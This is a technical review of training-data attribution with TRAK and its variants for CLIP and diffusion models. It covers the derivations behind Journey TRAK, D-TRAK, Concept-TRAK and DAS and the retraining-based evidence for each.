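# TRAK for diffusion models, CLIP and language models, including D-TRAK and DsDm

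## How TRAK works and how it was carried over to CLIP

Training-data attribution gives each example in a model's training set a score for its effect on a chosen output of the trained model, such as a wrong label for a photograph, a generated picture that resembles an artist's work, or a false sentence from a language model. Attribution methods aim to predict how that output would have differed if the model's developers had left some of the examples out. Retraining the model without those examples gives the answer directly, but it requires a full training run for each set of examples.

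TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, is one such method. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) derives it for classifiers, using the fact that, with the right choice of output, a classifier's training loss has the same form as that of logistic regression. Models that generate images or text, or that match images to captions, have other losses, so anyone who applies TRAK to them has to replace parts of the derivation. It is not obvious that the resulting scores still mean the same thing.

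### Predicting what retraining would do

To make effects on a model's output measurable, the model output function f(z; θ) maps an example z and the model's parameters θ to a single real number, such as the loss on z or the model's confidence in the correct label. Training on a set S produces parameters θ*(S), and attribution concerns how f(z; θ*(S′)) varies across subsets S′ of S.

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the training data, recorded each classifier's output on a fixed example, and fitted a regression from subset membership to output. They call the fitted function a datamodel. In its linear form it has one weight per training example, and the predicted output for a subset is the sum of the weights of the examples in it, plus a constant. The function uses only the presence or absence of each example, not its contents.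 Even so, predicted outputs correlated with the outputs of retrained models at above 0.99. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images, chosen using the weights, was enough to make retrained models misclassify the test image.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 classifiers on half-size subsets of CIFAR-10 alone, which was feasible because each one took 17 seconds to train on a single graphics processor. That many training runs would be infeasible for a model that takes days to train.

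Park and colleagues kept the standard and looked for a way to meet it with less computation. They grade attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, they draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each half its size, and train five models on each subset. For a given query example, they average the five models' outputs to reduce variation from the random seed, which gives one actual output per subset. They then predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over 2,000 queries. A value of 1 means that the scores put all 100 subsets in the right order, and 0 means that the predicted order is uncorrelated with the actual one. This evaluation requires 500 trained models, but a researcher only has to train them once, on a small test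 bed.

The table gives the LDS that Park and colleagues report on four classification tasks, and the number of trained models used to compute each set of scores. CIFAR-2 consists of the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10, and the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. TracIn is an older method that sums the inner products of training and query gradients over checkpoints of a training run.

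| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5 models) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.056 (100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) |

Datamodels can become more accurate than TRAK if one trains enough models for them, so TRAK's advantage is that it needs less compute, not that it reaches the highest accuracy. The correlations are also modest in absolute terms. On ImageNet, TRAK's correlation of 0.188 is far higher than TracIn's but still too low to predict the results of retraining accurately.

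### From a neural network to a logistic regression

Statisticians have long had a fast and accurate way to estimate how removing one training example changes a logistic regression. TRAK approximates the network as a logistic regression and then applies this estimate.

The conversion starts by linearising the output function around the trained parameters θ*:

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ*) + ∇f(z; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*)

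The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, and the gradient ∇f(z; θ*) takes the place of the input features in an ordinary regression. For a classifier, Park and colleagues choose f = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the correct class, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. They choose this f because the usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is exactly the logistic regression loss, for any number of classes. The argument for the linear approximation relies on earlier work on the neural tangent kernel, the table of inner products between examples' gradients. The "after kernel" in TRAK's name is that kernel computed at the end of training.

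A gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, which is far too many for a regression. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P to get a projected gradient φ(z) = Pᵀ∇f(z; θ*) with a few thousand entries. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such a projection roughly preserves inner products, and the regression depends on the gradients only through these inner products. Beyond a certain point, the LDS fell as the projection dimension grew, and Park and colleagues suspect that the compression acts as a useful regulariser.

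Next comes the estimate itself. Take a logistic regression at its optimum, delete training example i, and move one Newton step towards the new optimum, i.e. jump to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation to the loss. The output on z then changes by about

φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here Φ is the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients of all training examples, R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ is the leverage of example i, a measure of how strongly the fit depends on that one point. Park and colleagues drop R and the denominator. What remains, written for all training examples at once, is TRAK's single-model formula:

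τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ

The factor φ(z) describes the query. Multiplying by Φᵀ compares it with every training example, so that examples whose gradients point the same way score high. The inverse (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ discounts directions that a large part of the training set shares, since agreement along those directions does little to distinguish one example from another. The residual weight Q is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − pᵢ, and it shrinks the score of any training example that the model already fits well. An example with p close to 1 has almost no effect on the parameters, so removing it should change little.

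To see what Q does, suppose the projection has one dimension, three training examples have features 2, 1 and −1, and the query has feature 3. Then ΦᵀΦ = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the query factor is 3/6 = 0.5. Without Q, the scores are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, so the first example scores highest. With residual weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in Q, the scores become 0.10, 0.25 and −0.20. The second example now scores highest because the model already fits the first one well.

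Park and colleagues measured how much each factor matters on CIFAR-2, averaging over many models. The full formula reached an LDS of 0.499. Without Q it fell to 0.391, and without the inverse matrix to 0.056, about the level of TracIn. Restoring R, which is part of the Newton formula, lowered the score to 0.403. The classifier version of TRAK therefore omits R because of an experimental result, even though this departs from its derivation. The later variants depart from it further.

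TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on its own random subset of the data. It does this because networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave quite differently, and data attribution cannot explain those differences. It averages Q separately from the rest of the formula and multiplies the two averages, which did better than averaging the finished scores (0.499 against 0.416). Several checkpoints from each run can replace independent models. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, against 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Finally, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on few training examples. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks.

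### What has to be chosen anew outside classification

TRAK defines its output function, the gradients it uses as features, and Q in terms of the correct-class probability, which most models outside classification don't have. In an appendix, Park and colleagues sketch a general recipe that allows any output function f, as long as the training loss L is a convex function of f. The entries of Q then become the derivative ∂L/∂f (up to sign, this is 1 − p in the classifier case). The hard part is choosing an f that is close to linear in which examples were present during training, since otherwise no additive score can predict it.

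Using the loss itself as the output, f = L, is the most tempting choice but has two drawbacks. The derivative ∂L/∂f is then 1 for every example, so Q drops out of the formula. Park and colleagues also expect this choice to give poor scores, because the loss is a sharply curved function of better-behaved outputs such as the log-odds, and a linear approximation misses the curvature.

Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, make these choices awkward. Training starts from a real image x₀ and blends it with random noise ε:

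xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The step number t sets how much noise is mixed into the image, from slight grain at small t to almost pure noise at the largest t. A network ε_θ(xₜ, t), called the noise predictor, estimates the noise from the noisy image xₜ and the step number. It is trained to minimize the denoising loss, written L_Simple in the papers. This loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over images, steps and draws of the noise ε. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the predictor repeatedly, removing part of the estimated noise each time, until a clean image remains. This often takes hundreds of steps.

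A diffusion model has no equivalent of a correct class. Its network outputs values for a whole image at each step, and the finished picture comes from many passes through that network. One way to adapt TRAK is to define an output function for a single denoising step. Another is D-TRAK, which takes its features from the gradient of a function other than the training loss. Language models are closer to classification, TRAK's original setting, because predicting a token is a classification over the vocabulary. Their output function is a sum of log-odds over tokens. CLIP is also closer to that setting, and Park and colleagues, who developed TRAK, adapted it to CLIP themselves.

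### CLIP as two matching problems

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and captions into a shared space, where a picture should land near its own caption. Training takes a batch of n image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j. The loss rewards high similarity for the true pairs Sᵢᵢ and low similarity for all the mismatched ones. For pair i it is

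L = −log p₁ − log p₂

where p₁ is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from the captions in the batch, and p₂ is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. Each of these is a classification problem in which the rest of the batch supplies the wrong answers. Park and colleagues accordingly use the sum of the two log-odds as the output function:

f = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + log(p₂/(1 − p₂))

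In terms of similarities, the first term equals −log Σ exp(Sᵢⱼ − Sᵢᵢ), with the sum running over the wrong captions j ≠ i. (Their printed formula includes j = i as well, which taken literally would give back the negative of the loss.)

The reduction to logistic regression is slightly less exact for CLIP than for a classifier. The CLIP loss depends on the two log-odds separately, not only on their sum, so one residual weight per pair cannot always reproduce the loss gradient exactly. The TRAK library's source code uses one minus the average of p₁ and p₂ as this weight, which is exact when the two probabilities are equal or the two log-odds have the same gradient. In other cases the error is probably small, since both probabilities concern the same pair.

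To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and computed TRAK scores from 100 models with 20,000 projected dimensions. For each of 100 random target pairs from the validation set, they deleted the highest-scored training pairs, retrained ten times on the rest, and measured how much the similarity between the target's image and caption dropped. Deleting the 400 pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36 on average. Deleting the target's 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by 0.11, and deleting pairs selected with TracIn made no significant difference.

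Park and colleagues divide the raw cosine similarity by the range between its 5th and 95th percentiles over the whole dataset. A drop of 0.36 therefore means that the raw cosine similarity fell by a little over a third of that range.

The gap between TRAK and the nearest neighbours is the more interesting part of this result because most people would try similarity first. Individual cases suggest where the two methods differ. For one target, the nearest neighbour in CLIP space was a picture of a polar bear, to which TRAK gave a negative score. Another target was a picture of giraffes whose caption didn't mention giraffes. Its nearest neighbours also showed giraffes, while the top TRAK examples were image-caption pairs whose captions contained the phrase "a couple of animals", whatever the animals were. *GUDA* (2026) reports something similar for diffusion models and groups of training images.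 Average CLIP similarity could be competitive at ranking the groups by influence but was typically weaker at identifying the single most influential one.

The removal test is good evidence that TRAK finds pairs that matter to CLIP, because every number in it comes from actual retraining. But it covers only the top-ranked pairs. Park and colleagues report no LDS for CLIP, so it is unknown whether summing the scores predicts the results of training on random subsets, or whether the negative scores are reliable.

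### Pairs that share a batch

Unlike in a classifier, the probabilities p₁ and p₂ in CLIP depend on the other pairs in the batch, so the output for a pair is not a function of that pair and the parameters alone, as the TRAK tutorial on CLIP notes. The library therefore simulates a batch. It computes embeddings for a large sample of pairs beforehand and, by default, draws 300 of them at random to serve as the wrong answers. These embeddings stay fixed, so the gradient for a pair reflects only changes in the embeddings of its own image and caption. The residual weight, however, is computed from the batch the user passes in. Users can easily get the batch size wrong, because a batch with a single pair has no wrong answers, which makes the probability 1 and the weight 0.

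CLIP also poses a theoretical problem. TRAK's derivation assumes that the training loss is a sum with one term per example, so that removing an example deletes its term and leaves the others unchanged. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, point out that contrastive losses do not have this form. Removing a pair from CLIP's training set removes its own matching problems, but it also removes a wrong answer from the problems of every pair that would have shared a batch with it. At the batch size of 600 that Park and colleagues used, this affects 599 other pairs in each such batch. TRAK's score for a pair counts only its own matching problems. Deng and colleagues propose a general remedy and check it against leave-one-out retraining on survival analysis, network embeddings and search ranking, but not on CLIP.

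*Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) derives the missing part for CLIP's loss. It splits a pair's influence into a positive component, from the pair's own matching problems, and a negative component, from its use as a wrong answer in other pairs' matching problems. It gets the negative component by multiplying the pair's entries in the other pairs' denominators by a factor ζ, letting ζ go from 1 to 0, and keeping the linear term of the expansion. Differentiating gives the pair's share of each denominator, so wrong answers that nearly match should count most. The 2024 text prints this fraction inverted, which would give the most weight to the wrong answers that are easiest to reject.

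The experiments in this work are less convincing than the argument. They fine-tune an existing CLIP model on small classification datasets and measure overall accuracy rather than the effect on a chosen pair. On Food101, a set of food photographs, deleting up to 30% of the data in order of estimated value lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 84.1%. In another comparison, removing the most valuable 10% before retraining gave accuracies within 0.15 points of removing a random 10% on all three datasets, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Xie, Ren and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, still on the premise that classical influence functions fail for contrastive learning. That premise seems right, but it is unclear how large the neglected component is in a CLIP model trained from scratch. If it were dominant, the MS COCO removal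 test would be hard to explain.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of that test, so the drop of 0.36 still comes from a single set of experiments. The nearest independent evidence is in *Captured by Captions* by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), who also trained CLIP models on COCO. They trained models with and without a set of candidate pairs and measured how much better each candidate's image and caption aligned when the pair was in the training data. The average gain was 0.438 on their scale. They then gave 500 of 5,000 candidates wrong or imprecise captions. Those pairs gained 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones. Wang and colleagues computed no TRAK scores, and they measured each pair's effect on itself rather than on other pairs. But the pattern fits the reasoning behind Q, that training on an example changes a model most when the model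 would otherwise fit that example badly.

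## Attributing each denoising step of a diffusion model

Different training images may be responsible for different features of a generated image, such as the background or the animal in front of it. A single score per training image mixes these together. It is also unclear how to check such a score. With a classifier, one can retrain on less data and compare the two models' outputs on the same photograph, but an image generator's outputs are random, so it is less obvious what to compare.

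*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) addresses both difficulties by attributing one denoising step at a time. Some of TRAK's developers co-wrote it, and later papers call the method Journey TRAK.

### The images still within reach

During generation, the steps count down from 1,000 to 0. If one stops at step t, keeps the partly denoised image xₜ, and runs the remaining steps many times, the final images differ because the sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step. At step 1,000 the runs can produce anything the model can generate, and at step 0 only the finished image is left. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this distribution of possible final images, written p(·|xₜ), to the training data. Their scores estimate which training images make the model more or less likely to generate the images in it.

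This choice saves computation, because a gradient through one step needs a single backward pass, while a gradient through the whole generation would need up to 1,000. The scores also differ a great deal between steps. For one generated picture of a red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score of any training image at early steps, while the shape of the car was forming. At later steps it had the lowest, possibly because of the grass. Across 100 generated images, scores computed about 500 steps apart were almost uncorrelated.

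The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each training image, average the denoising loss over several random draws of the noise and the step number. Take the gradient of this average and project it, to 4,096 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 16,384 for MS COCO. These are the rows of TRAK's matrix Φ.
2. Estimate the final image from xₜ in one go, by removing all the predicted noise at once: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ. This approximates the average of the reachable images, and replaces up to t passes through the network with one.
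3. Add fresh noise to x̂₀ at level t, 20 times over, and sum the squared errors of the network's guesses at that noise. This sum is the output function fₜ, and its projected gradient is gₜ.
4. Combine the two as in TRAK, τₜ = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹gₜ, and average over the trained models.

The natural output function would be the likelihood of generating the reachable images, but its gradient takes a lot of compute. The third step uses the denoising loss as a proxy because a model that denoises an image well also tends to give it a high likelihood.

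One gradient per training image is enough, even though the network outputs 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10 and a direct application of TRAK would linearise each of them and store a gradient for each. The loss is a single number, and a training image can change the parameters only through the gradient of its loss. This gradient is a sum over pixels, in which the error at each pixel multiplies the gradient of that pixel's prediction. φᵢ therefore already includes the errors, which Q would supply separately for a classifier.

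This argument justifies φᵢ but not the inverse matrix. For a squared error, the Newton step uses a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs. Here ΦᵀΦ is built from gradients of the loss instead, so an image that the model denoises well contributes little to it. Only experiments can show how much this departure from the derivation matters.

Training on an image moves the parameters against its loss gradient, so when φᵢ and gₜ point the same way, adding the image lowers the loss fₜ. A training image with a positive score therefore steers generation towards the reachable pictures, and one with a negative score steers it away from them. Predicting fₜ itself, as the LDS requires, means flipping the sign of the scores.

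### How a horse forms

Step-by-step scores are useful for explaining a feature only if the feature forms within a few steps. To check this, Georgiev and colleagues took a horse image generated by a CIFAR-10 model, sampled from p(·|xₜ) at many steps, and used a classifier to measure how often the result was a horse. The share rose steeply between about step 650 and step 500. They found similarly abrupt changes in Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, for instance in whether a woman's blouse would be white or dark. They did not compute attribution scores for that model.

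The training images with the highest scores began to show horses at around step 575, as the feature was forming. From about step 500, the images with the lowest scores showed horses too. A negative example is supposed to lead away from the picture, but by then every image the model can reach contains a horse. Details such as the horse's colour are still open, and the training images that affect them are pictures of other horses. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a negative score can't be read as "unlike this picture", but it rests on visual inspection of examples rather than a separate test.

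Some features form during the same steps, so attributing by step cannot separate them. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mark a patch of the image by hand and count only the errors inside it when computing fₜ, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For images generated by a model trained on MS COCO, attributing a patch at step 400 brought up training images relevant to the object in that patch. They support this only with examples and did not test it by retraining.

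### Tests by retraining

For the main tests, Georgiev and colleagues trained 100 models on CIFAR-10 and 50 on MS COCO (20 according to their appendix). The COCO models are latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed encoding of the image. They compared their method with two measures of similarity between the generated image and each training image, one using raw pixels and the other CLIP embeddings.

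They measured the LDS at every hundredth step, using the same retraining design as the original TRAK tests. On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity was competitive, especially at the noisy start of generation, but only the TRAK scores predicted the retrained models' outputs along the whole trajectory on both datasets. However, the output in this test is fₜ, the same stand-in used to compute the scores. A good LDS therefore shows that the scores predict a loss, but it doesn't show whether they predict which images the model generates.

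In the removal test, Georgiev and colleagues took 50 generated images per dataset and, for each one, deleted the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at step 400 and retrained. They then generated 5,000 final images from x₄₀₀ with the original model, and another 5,000 from x₄₀₀ with the retrained model substituted only between steps 400 and 300. A strict test of the scores for step 400 would substitute the model at that step alone, but the effect of one step could be too small to measure, so they used 100 steps and assumed that scores change slowly over that range.

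They compared the two sets using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart the means and covariances of the images' features in a pretrained classifier are, and is 0 when these statistics are identical. At all three sizes, deleting the images that TRAK selected raised the FID more than deleting the images most similar by either measure.

The last test looks at the finished image rather than at 100 steps of generating it. It relies on the fact that two models trained separately on the same data tend to generate nearly the same image from the same random seed. Georgiev and colleagues took 60 generated CIFAR-10 images, deleted the training images that scored highest at step 300, retrained, and generated again from the same seeds, using the new model for every step. They measured the pixel distance between the old and new images and concluded that the deleted images had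 a significant effect on the full process. This is encouraging because training images that score highest for one step might not have mattered for the other 999.

Both deletion tests are stronger evidence than the LDS here because they are based on generated images. But similarity is a weak baseline, and none of these tests includes another gradient-based method.

### One score for the finished picture

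In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared Journey TRAK with plain TRAK at attributing the finished picture rather than individual steps. Each method had to give every training image a single score, and they evaluated the scores by how well they predicted the picture's denoising loss, averaged over all 1,000 steps. To get a single score from Journey TRAK, they averaged its scores over 50 sampling steps. On generated images from CIFAR-2 (here cars and horses), with training gradients averaged over 100 timesteps, Journey TRAK reached an LDS of 12.21%. Plain TRAK, which takes the gradient of the finished picture's denoising loss, reached 15.87%.

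Plain TRAK also scored higher on the other four datasets, where Journey TRAK scored between 7.26% and 13.31%. With only 10 timesteps, Journey TRAK scored higher than plain TRAK on CIFAR-2 (7.73% against 5.78%), perhaps because it still used 50 steps on the query side.

This is the main objection to the method, but it applies to only one use of it. Zheng and colleagues say the low scores are expected, because Georgiev and colleagues designed the method for half-denoised images. Averaging also loses the method's distinctive feature, a separate score for each step. If a photograph of a red car has a strongly positive score for a picture at one step and a strongly negative score at another, the two partly cancel, and the average is hard to interpret. However, someone dividing a payment among artists still needs a single number, and Journey TRAK doesn't provide a good one.

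### Gradients that depend on the timestep

In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) also object to having many scores per image, and they found a second problem when they tried to produce a single score. They extended TracIn, an older method based on inner products of gradients. During training, each image gets a random timestep in each pass over the data, and their method computes the image's gradient at that same timestep. In their model trained on 10,000 paintings, gradients were much larger at noisy timesteps, so an image that happened to get one looked influential for almost any query.

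To measure the effect, they took 500 training images with scores near zero for a test image and recomputed each score at the timestep that gives the largest gradient. This change alone moved the images up an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000 by size of influence.

To remedy this, Diffusion-ReTrac scales each gradient to length 1 before multiplying. Among the ten highest-scored training images for each of 16 test images, the share of distinct images rose from 0.313 to 0.956 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and from 0.293 to 0.812 on the paintings. This doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, since random scores would also produce lists with few repeated images. Better evidence comes from a model trained on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. Zeros often came out as top influences on aeroplanes, and the scaling largely stopped this.

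Journey TRAK averages each training gradient over several timesteps, so a single unlucky draw matters less. The noisy timesteps can still dominate the average.

### From steps to concepts

Denoising steps and image patches are indirect ways to single out a feature. In a pencil drawing of Pikachu, the character and the pencil style occupy the same pixels, but the character's owner cares only about the character. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt to single out the feature instead.

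For the query, they run the network on the same noisy image with two prompts, "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The difference between the two noise predictions is the direction that adds Pikachu. They replace the denoising loss with one whose gradient moves the network's prediction along this direction. For each training image, they use a loss that moves the one-step estimate x̂₀ towards that image. After applying TRAK's projection and inverse matrix, a training image scores high if learning from it would change the network in the same way as strengthening the Pikachu concept would.

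The method makes two further changes that reduce noise in the gradients. It produces the noisy version of a training image by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the image, which avoids random draws. It also scales the gradient at each timestep to length 1, as Diffusion-ReTrac does.

Each of their controlled tests leaves one combination of features out of the training data. The first model was trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but no red triangles. The second was trained on celebrity portraits, but none of smiling men with glasses. Both models can generate the missing combination. The table gives the share of the ten highest-scored training images that contain the feature in question, averaged over features. DAS (Diffusion Attribution Score) is a later whole-image method.

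| Method | Shapes, seen | Shapes, unseen | Portraits, seen | Portraits, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TRAK | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

When a combination of features appears in the training data, whole-image methods can do just as well, since a training image that resembles the generated one usually shares its features. But for red triangles, DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles, which match the shape but not the colour.

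A larger test was to find, among 100,000 other images, the examples used to add a new word to Stable Diffusion's vocabulary. On a subset of 48 cases, TRAK placed 4% of the examples in its top ten. The concept loss raised this to 26.1%, the new training loss to 33.5%, the deterministic sampler to 56.4%, and gradient scaling, the simplest change, to 95.5%. Results were weaker with pictures of similar animals. For cats, 92.5% of the top images contained cats, but for jaguars only about 19% contained jaguars.

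These tests measure retrieval, so Concept-TRAK has much less causal evidence behind it than Journey TRAK. A training image can contain a triangle without having taught the model anything about triangles. In the vocabulary test, Park, Lai and colleagues froze the network's weights and trained only the new word, so the images the method had to find had never changed the parameters whose gradients it compares. They argue that the LDS does not suit concepts, because half of a dataset usually still contains enough examples to teach one, and that retraining text-to-image models is too expensive. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out a removal test on the coloured shapes, and they do not report one.

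In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) also separate features, but by giving each group of the network's parameters its own weight in the score. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 images, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, so here the network had trained on the images to be found. They then generated pictures that combined one of each. Gradients from earlier layers were best at finding the training images with the right style, while particular attention components were best for the background.

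## D-TRAK and its theoretically unjustified gradients

In the comparison of Journey TRAK with plain TRAK on finished pictures, D-TRAK beat both. On generated CIFAR-2 images it reached an LDS of 25.67%, almost ten points more than plain TRAK. Zheng and colleagues found D-TRAK by chance while trying out variants, and following TRAK's derivation would not lead to it.

That derivation requires the projected gradients of the quantity being explained, which here is the denoising loss. Training minimises the same function, so Q becomes the identity matrix and the method reduces to plain TRAK for diffusion models.

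D-TRAK drops Q from the TRAK formula and takes the features from the gradient of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², the squared norm of the predicted noise. Training never minimises this function, and its value doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because it doesn't contain the true noise ε. Even so, its scores predicted the denoising loss better than scores from the gradient of the denoising loss itself.

### The two gradients

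Let J be the Jacobian of the noise predictor, i.e. the matrix of derivatives of every output value with respect to every parameter. For one noisy image, the two gradients are

denoising loss: 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀJ

squared norm: 2ε_θᵀJ

Suppose the image has two pixels, the true noise is ε = (1.0, −0.5), the prediction is ε_θ = (0.9, −0.6), and J is the identity. The gradient of the denoising loss is then (−0.2, −0.2), and the gradient of the prediction's squared norm is (1.8, −1.2). The second is much longer and almost at right angles to the first, so the two methods can easily give different answers about which training images resemble the query.

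Zheng and colleagues interpolated between D-TRAK and TRAK with features of the form 2(ηε_θ − (1 − η)ε)ᵀJ. Setting η = 1 gives D-TRAK, and η = 0.5 gives TRAK, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the LDS. TRAK had the lowest LDS of all the settings, and the score rose as η moved towards 0 or 1. At η = 0, only the added noise multiplies J, not the prediction error, but these features still did better than TRAK's.

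A well-trained predictor outputs something close to ε, so the features at the two ends are nearly the same except for their sign. In the example they are (−2.0, 1.0) and (1.8, −1.2). TRAK's formula multiplies the query's features by those of the training images, so reversing the sign of both leaves the scores unchanged. The two ends therefore give nearly the same result, which makes the result at η = 0 less strange. Near η = 0.5 the two large terms cancel and leave only the small prediction error, and the scores there are poor.

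Zheng and colleagues suggest that norm-based functions better retain the information in J. They did not measure that information, so this is a conjecture, but some of their other variants fit it. The plain average of the predicted noise values, whose gradient weights every row of J equally, scored 29.15% on CIFAR-2 validation images at 100 timesteps, close to the squared norm's 30.81%. The maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value in the predicted noise, scored only 11.54%, well below TRAK's 19.50%. Its gradient uses only one row of J for each noisy image. With 1,000 timesteps it matched TRAK, perhaps because different timesteps use different rows.

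Zheng and colleagues point out that in the original TRAK experiments on classifiers, too, gradients of the loss gave worse scores than gradients of the log-odds, even when the loss was the quantity to predict. In both settings, using the loss as the output function moves the error from Q into the features.

### How large the improvement is

To measure the LDS, Zheng and colleagues trained models on 64 random halves of each dataset. For ArtBench-2, which consists of 5,000 post-impressionist and ukiyo-e paintings, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA. This technique trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The table gives the LDS in per cent. The CIFAR-2 rows use 4,096 projected dimensions and the others use 32,768.

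| Query images | Timesteps | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, validation | 10 | 10.66 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-2, validation | 100 | 19.50 | 30.81 |
| CIFAR-2, validation | 1,000 | 22.42 | 32.37 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 100 | 10.33 | 16.11 |
| ArtBench-2, generated | 100 | 20.02 | 26.53 |

D-TRAK also needs less computation. With 10 timesteps it scored higher than TRAK with 100 on every dataset, and its score depends less on the choice of timesteps. On generated CIFAR-2 images, using the 100 least noisy timesteps instead of 100 evenly spaced ones lowered TRAK's score from 16.13% to 8.97%, but D-TRAK's only from 26.02% to 25.16%.

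D-TRAK also beats TRAK in a removal test, as it does on the LDS. For each of 60 generated images, Zheng and colleagues deleted each method's 1,000 highest-scored training images, retrained, and generated again from the same seed. A lower CLIP similarity between the old and new images means the deleted images mattered more. The median similarity on CIFAR-2 was 0.881 with D-TRAK and 0.943 with TRAK, and on ArtBench-2 it was 0.769 and 0.840. The test is coarse because it removes a fifth of each training set, but it doesn't measure the denoising loss, so D-TRAK's advantage is not an artefact of predicting that loss.

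D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK nearly disappears in some conditions. The figures above use the final checkpoint of training, which is the best one for D-TRAK but not for TRAK. On ArtBench-2, TRAK roughly caught up when it used its best checkpoint and 1,000 timesteps. Zheng and colleagues consider 1,000 gradients per image unrealistic, though, and finding the best checkpoint takes further computation. Averaging over eight models had a similar effect at 100 timesteps, with 26.50% for TRAK and 27.20% for D-TRAK on generated ArtBench-2 images, but on CIFAR-2 it still left a gap of seven points. So the loss gradient seems to contain much of the same information as D-TRAK's gradient in a noisier form, at least for the fine-tuned model.

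The choice of damping is a more serious concern. Both methods add a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to ΦᵀΦ before inverting it, which limits the effect of directions in which the training gradients hardly vary. Zheng and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 5,000,000 on the LDS benchmark itself and reported each method's best score. The comparison is fair to both, but someone who has not retrained dozens of models cannot tune λ this way.

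### Whether the loss is the wrong target

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, presented at ICLR in 2025, that both methods measure the wrong quantity. Two models can have the same denoising loss but generate different pictures, because their predictions can be equally far from the true noise in different directions. The paper's extreme example is a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. If the model were retrained without the cats, the same seed would probably give a dog, but the loss might not change at all.

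Their method, DAS, therefore compares the predictions of the two models directly. The influence of training image i is the average of ‖ε_θ − ε_θ∖ᵢ‖², where ε_θ∖ᵢ is the noise predictor after retraining without that image. To avoid the retraining, they linearise the predicted noise in the parameters and estimate the change in the parameters with one Newton step. At a given timestep this gives

‖ g(x)ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹gᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ) ‖²

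Here g is the gradient of the predicted noise, G collects these gradients for the training set, rᵢ is the prediction error on training image i, and hᵢ is that image's leverage. The expression is close to the Newton formula behind the original TRAK. The error is again a separate factor, in the place that Q has for classifiers, but the square is new.

To support the choice of target, Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 random CIFAR-2 images, retrained the model, and compared 60 pairs of images generated before and after. The pixel distance between the paired images correlated at 0.485 with the difference in predicted noise, but only at 0.257 with the difference in loss. In one pair the losses differed by 0.0007, although the distance between the images was among the five largest.

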